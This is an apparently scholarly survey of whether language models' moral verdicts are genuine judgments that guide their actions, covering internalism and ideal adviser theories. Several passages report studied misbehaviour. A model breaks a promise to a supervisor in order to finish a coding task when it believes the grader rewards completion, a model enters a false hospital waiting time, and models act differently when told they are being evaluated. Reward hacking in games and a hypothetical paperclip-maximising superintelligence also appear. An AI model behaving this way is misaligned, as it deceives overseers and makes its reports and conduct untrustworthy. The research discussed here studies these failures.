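We can't assume that a language model wants anything. But motivation in the broad sense is only a tendency to act, so we can look for it in what a model does. We could reasonably say that a model has moral motivation if its verdicts have a stable tendency to shape its choices when it acts as an agent.

A tendency is stable if it persists when the scenario is reworded, and a stable tendency can be weak. If a model's verdict against lying lowered the rate at which it lies from 60% to 50%, the model would have some moral motivation, although it would still lie half the time. The verdict also has to affect the choice, not just agree with it, because the same training might have produced both. To show this, researchers would have to change the verdict, keep the instructions and incentives the same, and see whether the choice changes. Finally,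 the choice has to be an action in the model's environment, such as sending a message or deleting a file. An answer to "What would you do?" is not enough, as the professors' claims about their emails illustrate.

Meeting this standard would not be enough to show that a model makes moral judgments, though simple internalists think it is necessary. An email program that deletes whatever it labels "spam" meets the standard, because its labels shape what it does, but nobody thinks the program disapproves of spam.

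### Comparing answers with other answers

Many experiments on this question compare two kinds of answer from the same model. For *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, such as the trolley problem and whether to break a promise. Other language models graded the justifications on Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral development, which runs from appeals to punishment and self-interest up to appeals to abstract principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' responses, compared with roughly 20% for people. Kasat and colleagues suspect that training has taught the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

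They also compared each justification with the option the model chose. Overall, the two were fairly closely associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But some models, especially GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, gave high-stage justifications for choices the researchers considered more typical of lower stages. It isn't clear that this is inconsistent, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and reasons at different stages can support the same choice. A man might refuse to steal a drug for his dying wife out of respect for property rights or out of fear of prison. The models also weren't acting, since they only stated their choice as part of the answer.

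In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, then had them choose among possible actions in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit posts asking for advice. The correlation between the values a model endorsed and the values its choices favoured averaged only 0.32, but it was 0.41 for the 47 people who took the same tests, so the models were not much less consistent than humans. A general ranking of values also doesn't settle what to do in a particular case. Someone who values security more than adventure can sensibly advise a friend to quit a miserable job. The same caution applies to *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), which found that six models' stated values poorly matched the actions they chose.

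Models look more consistent when the questions are about the same act. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, six models considered whether to report someone for assault, fraud or burglary. They nearly always answered that reporting was right, even when the culprit was a friend or relative, but they predicted that people would often keep quiet. Their answers to "Do you report?" were closer to their verdicts than to their predictions. But a language model has no friendship at stake and loses nothing by answering yes.

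### Putting the judge in the situation

Placing a model inside a scene can change its choice. *ABHBench* (2026) casts each model as an android that must decide whether to shoot. Rewriting the same scenes in the third person significantly changed some models' rates of shooting.

The hospital scenario in which OLMo-3 entered a false waiting time comes from an experiment on why such differences arise. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the bonuses and other incentives from the scenarios that had passed the screening, the share in which OLMo-3 usually chose against its own verdict fell from 19% to 10%. This suggests that a competing aim explains some of the gap. The fall in that share could be due to chance, but the effect was clearer in the probabilities that the model assigned to the options. Some of the remaining gap may arise because the model reasoned before giving its verdict but had to choose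 its action immediately, by replying with a single letter.

When the models had to think about what was at stake before acting, they chose the wrong option less often than when they used the same number of words to restate the situation. The difference was about 8 percentage points for OLMo-3 and 35 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In OLMo-3, a sentence naming the moral norm involved produced about a third of the effect. These results would be unexpected if moral considerations had no influence on the models' choices. The models' failure to act on their own verdicts looks more like a failure to recognise the case, or like the human weakness that a moment's thought can correct.

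Explicit reasoning does not always help, though. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested models on 4,941 scenarios and found that the models' dialogue departed from their stated values even when they reasoned first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue worked better than intervening in the reasoning.

Training also makes a difference. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu 3 start from the same pretrained network, but different developers trained them further. Llama chose against its verdicts more often under pressure, while pressure had no detectable effect on Tulu 3's choices. So we should not expect one answer for all language models.

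One of Reblitz-Richardson's results resembles the story of Huck. In a further set of scenarios, following a written approval rule would let an absent person come to harm, and the only way to prevent the harm was to break the rule openly. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule in 140 of 258 scenarios when it had to choose at once, but in only 65 after reasoning. In most of the cases that could show which choice agreed with its separate verdict, the verdict matched the choice it made after reasoning. Reblitz-Richardson looked at ten of the scenarios and would have broken the rule in nine. If breaking the rule was right, reasoning made the model's conduct worse while bringing it closer to the model's verdicts.

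### Paying to avoid a pig

In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) had nine models drive tractors in a simulated farm game. When an animal was in the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually took two units of fuel out of about two hundred. In one version, the instructions said that the game would score the crew on crops, teamwork and "your morality", without defining morality. In the other, they did not mention morality.

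With the moral criterion, five of the six models that reasoned before choosing drove over fewer than 6% of the animals. Without it, all six drove over more than 84%. Hitting a rock damaged the tractor, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so bad driving alone doesn't explain why they hit so many animals.

The fuel needed to go around an animal explains a little of this. Claude Sonnet 5 drove over 17% of the animals when going around took one unit of fuel and 39% when it took eight. But some models drove over animals even when going around took no fuel. The models' written reasoning suggests that they often didn't treat the choice as a moral one. With the moral criterion, Claude Haiku 4.5 described a pig as a living creature that a moral agent would avoid hurting, but without it, the model called the pig "just an obstacle". DeepSeek V3.1 considered whether it was supposed to avoid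 animals, then drove over the pig because the instructions mentioned no penalty.

GPT-4o mini comes closest to having no link between verdict and action. It drove over 98.8% of the animals with or without the moral criterion. But Brazilek and colleagues did not ask it whether this was wrong, so we can't tell whether it was ignoring a verdict or had none. A model might also think that flattening a pig in a game is harmless, as some of DeepSeek's reasoning suggests, and then doing so would not conflict with a verdict about real pigs. A model's conduct is also harder to interpret when it suspects a test. Sonnet 5 drove over 19% of the animals normally, but 10% when the researchers told it this was an evaluation.

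### Keeping a promise for the grader

A judge that acts on its verdicts can also mislead us. During training, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and the model may learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves like an honest one whenever the grader rewards honesty.

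To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each on invented documents such as memos and articles. The documents for one copy described company leaders who insist on honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost, while those for the other reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

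The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version's good behaviour depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, so someone who saw only the copy that nearly always kept its promise might have concluded too quickly that promises mattered to it. The released version of o3, which had further training, may be different.

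The method suggests a way to test whether a verdict itself has any influence. Researchers could teach a model that some harmless-looking act is wrong and see whether it stops doing it. But Højmark and colleagues found that models which learn what one authority prefers tend to infer that others prefer it too. A model taught that the act is wrong would probably infer that graders punish it, so the documents would also have to describe graders who reward it. If the model still did it less often, its verdict would be the more likely explanation.

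### When is the verdict at fault?

Whether it is wrong to eat beef depends on what happens to cattle and what people need, not on whether Hannah eats it. A judge's failure to act on a verdict is therefore not direct evidence that the verdict is false. But it can be indirect evidence, because some causes of that failure also make verdicts unreliable.

Insincerity is the clearest reason to distrust a judge's verdicts. If a speaker's verdicts depend on what the audience wants to hear, we learn little about the case from them. A reward-seeking model could have this fault even if its conduct matched its verdicts, since it might produce both to satisfy a grader. Instability is another reason for distrust. When Reblitz-Richardson reworded the question, OLMo-3 changed its answer about which option was right in 30% of scenarios. That is a reason to distrust its verdicts on those scenarios, however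 it acts.

If a judge fails to act on its verdict because it doesn't recognise that the verdict applies, its response depends on what we ask. Haiku could explain why a moral agent would spare a pig, so it might give a good verdict if someone asked about pigs. But a farmer who asked it only for the quickest way to bring in the corn might get a plan made without considering the pigs.

When a judge fails to act on its verdict because of weakness of will or a competing aim, the failure usually counts only against the agent, not the verdict. If Sonnet 5 drives over more animals as fuel gets more expensive, this gives us no reason to think it is wrong about whether animals matter. Competing aims can also distort verdicts, as when people who enjoy beef are too easily convinced that cattle don't mind. But a judge considering somebody else's choice may have no such aim, and then we should trust the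 verdict more than the conduct. In Huck's case we should trust the conduct more, because it responds to something about Jim that his verdict leaves out.

If a judge's verdicts have no link at all to how it acts, they may still be correct, even if internalists are right that they don't express moral judgments.

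## Are a language model's moral verdicts its own judgments?

Suppose developers trained a language model only on English books and newspapers from the 1850s, when most adults approved of teachers caning their pupils. A user asks it whether it is wrong to cane a seven-year-old for mistakes in his sums. The model's answer can be read in three ways, which lead to different predictions. It could be a report of what people would say, known as an inverted-commas judgment. It could belong to a role, such as a strict headmaster or an agreeable assistant, that the model plays because of its training or the user's instructions. Or it could express the model's own moral judgment.

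| What happens | Report | Role | Own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people approve of caning, but the best argument is against it | The model approves of caning | The model gives whatever answer suits the character | The model condemns caning, if it can follow the argument |
| The user asks "Would people call it wrong?" instead of "Is it wrong?" | The answer stays the same | The answer may change, because a character can disagree with most people | The answer may change |
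| The boy's mother asks instead of his teacher | The answer stays the same, unless the model reports what people like the asker think | The answer changes if the character likes to please | The answer stays the same, unless the asker's situation is morally relevant |

These tests are not perfect. People who think for themselves often agree with the majority, and a model could report what people would say after hearing a good argument rather than what they say now. Playing a role is especially hard to distinguish from making a judgment. A model that always played the same thoughtful character, who never flattered anyone, would give the same answers as a thoughtful judge.

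### Does a model answer as people do?

Most research on models' moral abilities scores models by whether they agree with people, so it can't show whether a model is making its own judgments or only reporting people's opinions. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 such evaluations. All but one tested models' verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference answer, often from crowd workers or experts. A model that only reported opinion accurately would do very well on many of these tests.

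More detailed comparisons count against the idea that models simply report what people would say. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either reports it or keeps quiet. Two groups of people had already rated the doctor's character and motives. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same ratings while playing invented respondents who resembled those groups. Both people and models generally rated the doctor more favourably for reporting the fraud. But people did not rate the doctor who reported it as wanting to help others any more than the one who kept quiet, and they attributed more hostility towards a colleague to the doctor who reported it. All five models rated that doctor as wanting to help more, by between 0.65 and 3.52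 points on a six-point scale, and their hostility ratings increased less than people's did.

If the models' verdicts were reports of what such people would say, they were all wrong in the same way, like the guesses of someone who admires whistleblowers and assumes that everyone else does too. Or they may have been accurate reports about a different population. The models learned from what people write, not from surveys, and journalists and novelists probably write more about brave whistleblowers than about spiteful ones.

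In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) varied dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They spelled out the good consequences, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the hostages the person's own family. Nearly all of the 22 models became more likely to endorse breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. People shifted in the same direction, but family affected them most (12 points) and consequences least (8 points). Most models shifted most in response to consequences.

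The human figures are close together and come from only 132 people, so a larger survey might change their order. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas often did not change their answers where people did. This is more telling, because an accurate reporter of opinion should match both people's original answers and their changes. However, the models chose between options such as "I kill the leader" and "I refuse to kill the leader", so the study measured stated choices rather than verdicts.

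### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

If a model plays an agreeable assistant, we would expect it to tell the teacher that caning is sometimes necessary and the mother that it is cruel. There is some evidence that models do this. Lu cites research in which models giving advice tended to tell users they were right instead of pointing out wrongdoing. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2022 study by Simmons in which models adapted their moral justifications to the user's apparent identity.

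But the models Wu and Dreher tested seem to have had a default outlook that a few personal details in the prompt did not replace. Changing the age of the invented respondents by about 16 years moved the models' ratings by at most 0.22 points, and usually by less than 0.10. Whether the respondent was a student made similarly little difference. These descriptions were brief, and longer ones might have had more effect.

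We would expect a judge, or a well-defined character, to give consistent verdicts. In an experiment described in *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), models contradicted their earlier verdicts when the scenarios changed only slightly and the ethical stance was held fixed. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* reports that the values GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed in the abstract accounted for 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgments of concrete cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people. Both models are now several generations old, and the human figures are also low. But inconsistency is a reason to doubt that a model has a settled moral view, whether its own or that of a character it is playing.

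### Moral concepts and moral reasons

A model could also produce moral language without having any organised moral concepts. Yu and colleagues looked for such concepts inside 14 open models, using a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They gave the models short descriptions of people violating each of these and recorded the models' internal activity. For each concern, they subtracted the average activity for other violations from the average for violations of that concern, which gave them a direction in the model's internal space. These directions also helped to separate Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about different moral concerns. Adding a direction to a model's activity as it answered shifted its moral judgments in predictable ways.

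Models already contained moral concepts of this kind before developers trained them to be assistants, which is good evidence that they do more than match moral words to other words. But having a concept doesn't show that a model's verdicts are its own judgments. An anthropologist needs the concept of sanctity to report what villagers think, and an actor may need it to play a priest. Researchers could learn more by strengthening the "care" direction in the model trained on Victorian books, then asking it both "Is caning wrong?" and "Would people call caning wrong?" If only the first answer changed, the verdict would not be just a report of what people think, although it could still belong to a role the model was playing.

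Other researchers examine models' reasons instead of their verdicts. For the MoReBench benchmark, philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and models' essays covered only about 60% to 75% of them. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had models write such lists themselves. In 100 cases, lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' lists. The models also listed much that the philosophers had left out. In the 100 cases that seemed most favourable to the philosophers, points listed only by a model outnumbered points listed only by a philosopher by more than two to one.

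Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's own rule that they should be general, and that rewriting them to fit it raised models' scores by 18 points on average. This seems a fair criticism of the scoring, but success at writing lists is weak evidence of moral understanding. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81% of the philosophers' content, while its essays scored only 54%. Naming the considerations that bear on a dilemma is evidently much easier than organising them into a good answer. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, by Haas and colleagues (2026), uses the term "facsimile problem" for the general difficulty that a model may imitate reasoning without understanding.

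### Semler's case against current systems

A moral judgment is a mental state, so a model without mental states makes no moral judgments. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that current AI systems have neither mental states nor moral understanding. The argument doesn't rely on their lacking consciousness, and Semler thinks an AI system without consciousness could in principle be a moral agent.

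Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have mental states, so Semler considers two theories. According to Daniel Dennett's, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it helps explain and predict its behaviour. For example, we can explain why a woman buys avocados by saying that she intends to make guacamole. Such explanations are less useful for a chatbot if its answers change with the wording of the question, because we would have to attribute new beliefs to it in every conversation. In a game of twenty questions, a person chooses an object at the start and sticks to it, but a chatbot may name a different object each time it regenerates its final answer. Semler concludes that we explain chatbots better by how developers built and trained them than by attributing beliefs and desires to them.

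On the other theory, mental states are internal representations of the world. Semler doubts that a system trained mainly to predict text represents anything beyond patterns in language, and thinks the evidence that it does is too patchy.

Goldstein and Levinstein, two philosophers more sympathetic to the idea that models have beliefs, suggest two ways of dealing with the instability. Each conversation might produce a different agent with its own beliefs, or all the conversations might serve one stable goal. Semler finds it implausible that a prompt could turn a non-agent into an agent. A stable goal may not involve wanting anything either, since a plant that grows towards the sun may have the goal of getting light, but it doesn't want to face the sun. Semler adds that although Lupita Nyong'o plays very different characters, her interviews give us independent evidence of what she thinks, and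 we have nothing similar for a chatbot.

Semler's argument about moral understanding starts from how developers train chatbots. People rank a model's possible answers, and the model learns to produce ones they would rank highly. Semler compares the model to a man who holds back a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. His reason for keeping quiet is not a moral one. Semler thinks that all of a chatbot's reasons are like this, because it would have given sexist answers if people had ranked them highly. It responds to people's rankings rather than to what makes an act right or wrong.

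Semler also cites evidence that models reason badly, including failures at long multiplication, chess and planning. This evidence comes from models such as GPT-4 and o1, and newer models are so much better that it no longer supports the conclusion. Better reasoning does less to weaken the argument about rankings, because even a system that reasons brilliantly could be reasoning about what people will approve of.

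### A functionalist reply

Functionalists think a state is a judgment because of what it does, such as responding to evidence, supporting further conclusions and guiding behaviour, whatever it is made of. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, proposes ten functional criteria for moral competence. But he concedes that language models lack genuine moral understanding, and asks only whether their behaviour is good enough for us to use them. A better reply to Semler would deny that a model's training determines what it responds to now.

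Parents love their children partly because ancestors who did so left more descendants. It doesn't follow that a father who comforts his daughter is trying to have more descendants. Similarly, people's rankings of a model's answers may explain why it condemns sexism, even if the model isn't tracking those rankings when it does so. Perhaps the model would have been sexist if people had ranked its answers differently. But many people would have been sexist if they had grown up in different families, and we don't conclude that their opposition to sexism is only obedience to their parents.

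To find out what a trained model tracks, we could teach it that its graders now prefer sexist answers and see whether its verdicts change. Højmark and colleagues' similar experiment on promises supports Semler's description of the late version of o3. But the early version was much less sensitive to the grader, so training a model with rewards isn't enough to make the description true of it.

Semler answers that children eventually learn to reflect on the principles they were taught. Lu also thinks an AI system must be able to reflect to have "its own ethics", and denies that current models meet that condition. But Lu's own example makes it harder to rule models out because of how they were trained. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied on human-written rules and on searching huge numbers of moves. AlphaGo learned much of its skill at Go from experience, and professional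 players now study moves it discovered. Lu thinks it is hard to deny that AlphaGo has some insight into Go. If it does, learning from rewards can't prevent a system from gaining insight, because AlphaGo also learned from rewards.

AlphaGo, though, was rewarded for winning, and a move in Go is good because it helps a player win. People's approval doesn't make a moral verdict correct, so a model trained on their rankings will gain insight into morality only to the extent that they reward it for being right rather than for pleasing them. Semler therefore has a good reason for suspicion but not a proof.

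The evidence so far suggests that a model giving a moral verdict is closer to playing a role than to reporting other people's opinions or judging independently. Models have a fairly persistent outlook that differs from the public's, but they also agree too readily with whoever is asking. The word "role" may be misleading, because an actor has her own opinions offstage, while a model may have none that differ from its character's. If the character became consistent, and changed its verdicts in response to good arguments rather than disapproval, functionalists would have a strong case for calling those verdicts the model's own.

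### Judging what somebody else should do

Internalists usually state their thesis about a person's judgments of what she herself ought to do. Bromwich, for example, discusses amoralists who seem unmoved by sincere first-person moral judgments. But when a woman asks a chatbot whether she may break a promise to her sister, the answer is about her conduct, not the chatbot's. Simple internalism, as stated, therefore implies nothing about whether that answer expresses a moral judgment.

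Internalists could extend the thesis to require that an adviser have some motivation to get the woman to keep her promise. But people judge that Brutus should not have stabbed Caesar, and nobody can be motivated to stop him now. The requirement may also be too easy to meet, because giving the advice could itself count as trying to influence her. Internalists could instead require that an adviser be disposed to feel something, such as anger at people who break promises like this one. That would allow for judgments about Brutus, but it would appeal mainly to those who already think that moral judgments involve emotions.

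A more promising requirement is that the adviser would be somewhat motivated to keep such a promise if he were in the woman's position. This follows from simple internalism if moral judgments are general, so that whoever judges that she ought to keep the promise must also judge that he himself ought to keep it in the same circumstances. Without some such extension, internalism has the odd result that a man could judge that anyone who finds a wallet ought to return it, find one himself, and be unable to conclude that he ought to return it, simply because he has no motivation to do so.

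If we accept this extension, simple internalism implies that an unmoved system's advice expresses no moral judgments. It also suggests a test: put the model in the situation it has given a verdict about, as Reblitz-Richardson did with Dana and the hospital figures. Since a model can't have a sister, testing a verdict that involves one would require a comparable situation, such as having promised a user not to change a file.

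### Learning from people who cared

A system might learn its moral words from people who were moved by their own judgments, yet never be moved by its own verdicts. Each version of internalism, if it also covers advice, implies something different about such a system.

| Version | What it implies about the system |
|---|---|
| Simple internalism | It makes no moral judgments |
| Conditional: psychologically normal | It makes moral judgments only if it is abnormal |
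| Conditional: practically rational | It makes moral judgments only if it is practically irrational |
| Conditional: morally perceptive | It may make moral judgments, but does not fully see what matters |
| Deferred: personal | It makes no moral judgments, because none has ever moved it |
| Deferred: communal | It may make moral judgments, if its training connects it closely enough to people who are moved |
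| Purposivism | It makes moral judgments only if one purpose of its verdicts is to motivate it |
| Tresan's non-constitutional internalism | Its beliefs may be moral judgments, if it belongs to our community |
| Kauppinen's split | It has no moral intuitions, but may have moral beliefs if it is irrational or only partly grasps moral concepts |

Some of these answers change depending on which group we compare the system with. A person who has never cared about morality is psychologically abnormal, but an unmoved system might be a normal example of its kind. If we judge it by human standards, it is abnormal and so may make moral judgments. If we compare it with similar systems, it is normal and unmoved, so it makes none. It would be strange if our choice of comparison group determined whether the system judged that breaking promises is wrong.

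Purposivism makes the answer depend on why developers trained the system as they did. If they wanted it only to inform users, its verdicts do not have the purpose of motivating it, so they express no moral judgments. If they wanted its verdicts to guide its conduct and the training failed, it may make moral judgments, though defective ones like Patrick's. Two systems could therefore give the same answers and make the same choices even though only one makes moral judgments.

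The communal versions of internalism are the most favourable to the system, because it learned from a community in which moral judgments do motivate people. Semler discusses a similar argument by David Chalmers that a being which could think and use language, but had never had any senses, could still refer to things in the world because its words would come from people who had encountered them. A model's word "wrong" might be about wrongness for the same reason. That would not be enough to make its verdicts judgments, since the words of a printed sermon are also about wrongness and the page they are printed on makes no judgments. Even if motivation in the community is enough, the system still needs moral beliefs of its own, and Semler argues that it has no beliefs at all.

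Externalism avoids the problem of motivation. Klincewicz and Frank (2018), in *Making Metaethics Work for AI*, consider which metaethical theories would suit an AI system that gives moral advice. According to Lu, they conclude that people could most easily accept the system's statements as moral judgments by combining externalism with cognitivism and the view that there are no moral facts. A false theory could still be convenient for people who want to build AI advisers, so Lu is right that this conclusion does not show the combination to be correct.

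### Would internalism make a superintelligence moral?

Olle Häggström has argued that if there are objective moral truths, if they are knowable, and if internalism is true, then a superintelligence, a system vastly more intelligent than people, would have to be moral, because it would know what it ought to do and so would be motivated to do it. The main assumptions have many supporters. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 65% of metaethicists favoured moral realism and 41% favoured internalism, although realists are probably less likely than others to be internalists.

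Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that this misunderstands internalism. Dung grants the strongest form of internalism about judgments, with no conditions on the judge. Even this form doesn't rule out a superintelligence whose only ultimate goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which writes excellent papers on ethics, tells us that killing is wrong, and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the system never sincerely judged that killing is wrong, which Dung calls "not comforting."

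Häggström could insist that a superintelligence would know every moral truth, and that it could not know that killing is wrong without judging that it is. But if judging requires motivation, we can't assume that intelligence alone would produce the judgment. Dung thinks there is some reason not to expect the motivation, because developers can train systems to pursue almost any reward, including pointless ones. Systems trained to play video games, for example, sometimes circle endlessly to collect points.

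McDowell's version of internalism is harder to answer this way. If seeing a situation correctly is enough to move someone, the paperclip-maker has missed something about killing, and we might expect a superintelligence not to miss it. But McDowell thinks people learn to see what matters by growing up with human concerns, not through general skill at solving problems. His view therefore gives us no reason to expect a system that cares only about paperclips to see what matters about killing.

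Sparks argues in *Machines and Moral Judgment* that machines which are both generally intelligent and good will have to make their own moral judgments. If Dung is right, developers could not ensure that a machine is good just by making it extremely skilled at ethical reasoning. They would also have to make its conclusions motivate it. Externalists and simple internalists would describe this same work differently. An externalist would say that the developers were giving a moral judge a motive it lacked, while a simple internalist would say that they were turning the machine into a moral judge.

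## Could an unmoved predictor say what our better-informed selves would want?

According to several theories in metaethics, what is good or right depends on what someone would want or approve of if they knew much more than people do. Working out what a person would want does not obviously require wanting anything oneself. So if one of these theories is correct, an unmoved system might get moral questions right by predicting what a better-informed person would want.

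### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes Lonnie, who feels miserable while travelling abroad and craves a glass of milk. He is homesick, but he is also dehydrated and can't tell that from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, whereas plenty of clear fluids would soon make him better.

To explain why milk isn't good for Lonnie although he wants it, Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about his own body, mind and circumstances, imagines each option vividly and makes no mistakes about how to get what he wants. We ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want himself to want if he were about to take Lonnie's place. He knows how unpleasant Lonnie finds clear drinks and what will happen if Lonnie goes without them, so he would want himself to want them. Roughly, something is good for a person if his fully informed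 self would want him to seek it.

An ideal adviser, such as Lonnie-Plus, is an improved version of a person. What the adviser wants for the actual person determines what is good or right for him. Other philosophers have used other kinds of imagined judges.

| Theory | Whose reaction counts | What the reaction settles |
|---|---|---|
| Roderick Firth's ideal observer (1952) | Anyone who knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly and is impartial, calm and consistent | An act is right if such an observer would approve of it |
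| Railton's informed self | The person herself, with full information | Something is good for her if she would want her actual self to seek it |
| David Lewis on valuing (1989) | People like us, under ideal conditions | Something is a value if we would then value it |
| Michael Smith's analysis of rightness (1994) | Everyone, if fully rational | An act is right if we would all want it done in those circumstances |

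In Lewis's definition, from the symposium by Smith and colleagues, to value something is to want to want it. A smoker who craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. The ideal conditions are those in which we imagine the thing in question as fully as we can.

Lonnie's case is not a moral one, and a thief's informed self might want him to get away with the theft. Railton accepts that some people may have interests in things we find repulsive, and explains moral rightness in terms of what informed people would approve of if everyone's interests counted equally. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith distinguished moral from non-moral value by what fully rational people's desires are about. He counted desires that people flourish, or that everyone receive equal concern and respect, as the moral ones.

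### Advice and example

An ideal adviser's wishes for us can differ from what he would do himself. Smith imagines a man who cares only about having as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. Eating an apple would give him more pleasure in the long run than eating a chocolate, so his fully rational self would simply eat the apple. But the actual man finds the chocolate so tempting that he can resist it only by doing something painful, such as pinching himself. Following his rational self's example would mean eating the apple however much the pinching hurts. Smith thinks the man clearly ought to follow his rational self's advice instead, which would depend on how much the pinching hurts.

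A predictor could therefore be right about how a fully rational person behaves and still give bad advice. A man with perfect self-control doesn't need to keep biscuits out of the house, but he may want his actual self, who lacks it, to do so. Tubert's *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* also defends the adviser model, and emphasises that the advice depends closely on the actual person's psychology. To predict that advice, a system would need to know a good deal about the person's weaknesses as well as what would be best for someone without them.

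### A true report from something that wants nothing

Suppose a predictor has Lonnie's medical records and detailed information about his tastes, and it reports that an informed Lonnie would want to drink clear fluids. On Railton's account, this report is true because of facts about Lonnie and his surroundings, such as his dehydration, the tastes he has or could acquire, and the drinks he can buy. Even the wishes of the informed Lonnie, whom Railton calls Lonnie-Plus, do not make the fluids good for Lonnie. Railton compares these wishes to a perfectly informed physicist's opinion that a sample of uranium has a one-in-five probability of decaying at a certain rate. She holds that opinion because of the laws of physics and the state of the sample, but her opinion does not make the probability one in five.

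The predictor's report is about Lonnie, so it would be just as true if the predictor had no desires of its own. Nor is it an inverted-commas judgment, which only reports what other people think. If everyone in Lonnie's hotel believes that milk settles the stomach, a system that reported their opinion would recommend milk, whereas the predictor reports what Lonnie would want if he were better informed.

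Smith's theory allows something similar for moral verdicts. If an act is right because fully rational people would want it done, then a predictor that correctly outputs what they would want has given a true verdict. If the predictor has beliefs at all, its belief may even have the same content as a moral judgment. A simple internalist would deny that this belief is a moral judgment, but on Smith's theory the verdict would still be true.

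### Believing it of oneself

Ines has promised to drive her father to hospital. She believes that if she were fully rational, she would want herself to keep the promise, but she feels no inclination to keep it. Under Smith's practicality requirement, she can still have made a moral judgment, but she is irrational because her desires do not cohere with it. She could restore coherence by coming to want to go or, if she has grounds, by giving up the belief.

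Railton does not accept such a requirement for morality. He discusses Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats when it suits him, agrees that this is unjust and asks why he should care. Railton thinks the knave may understand justice perfectly well. But he expects most people to hesitate to act on a desire if they become convinced that their informed selves would not want them to. He treats this as a fact about human psychology that need not hold as a matter of logic.

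The predictor that advises Lonnie is not incoherent in the way Ines is, because it reports what Lonnie's informed self would want, not what its own would. Similarly, a doctor can tell a patient to drink more water without being thirsty. Moral verdicts are less straightforward, because on Smith's analysis all fully rational agents would want the same thing for anyone in Ines's circumstances. If the predictor had a fully rational counterpart, that counterpart would also want the promise kept. But Smith counts something as an agent only if we need to attribute desires to it, and beliefs about how to satisfy them, to explain its behaviour. A predictor that wants nothing has no desires that could be improved or made coherent. An AI system that pursued goals of its own might be an agent in this sense. If it believed that it would want to keep its promises if it were fully rational, but had no tendency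 to keep them, Smith's complaint about Ines would apply to it too.

### Can one adviser know every life?

An adviser who compares two drinks needs to know much less than one who compares whole lives. If Tomás is deciding whether to become a monk or a jazz musician, his adviser has to know what living each life would be like for him. David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) argued that there may be no single viewpoint from which anyone could know both. The monk's contentment may depend on his never having wanted applause, and the musician's excitement may depend on his wanting it badly. A personality that lets someone fully appreciate one of these lives may prevent him from appreciating the other.

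We could imagine that the adviser lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all his memories at the end. But remembering a life among thousands of others may be very different from living it, and the recovered memories might overwhelm him. The order in which he lived the lives could also affect which one he preferred. If his advice would change depending on when he gave it or the order in which he learned the facts, defenders of the theory have to say which advice counts.

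Sobel also suggested that the adviser might want the actual person dead. An adviser used to a much richer life might regard the actual person's life as most of us regard life after a catastrophic brain injury.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, replied to these objections in comments on the essay *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He proposed that an AI system model possible lives abstractly without living through them, so it would have nothing to forget. He also doubts that living a life always gives the best view of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want this to count as a reason to give him any. This seems right about heroin, but it suggests that we should judge possible lives partly by our present values, and it's unclear when we should set those values aside. If Tomás now despises religion, that may be what stops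 him from appreciating the monastery. Yudkowsky admits that his answer only moves the difficulty elsewhere.

When better-informed versions of a person would give conflicting advice, Yudkowsky favours modelling many of them and letting them settle their differences in something like a parliament. Another commenter asks why voting should be an acceptable way to settle conflicts within a person if it is not acceptable between people. A predictor could at least report that the versions disagree, which might be the most accurate thing to tell Tomás.

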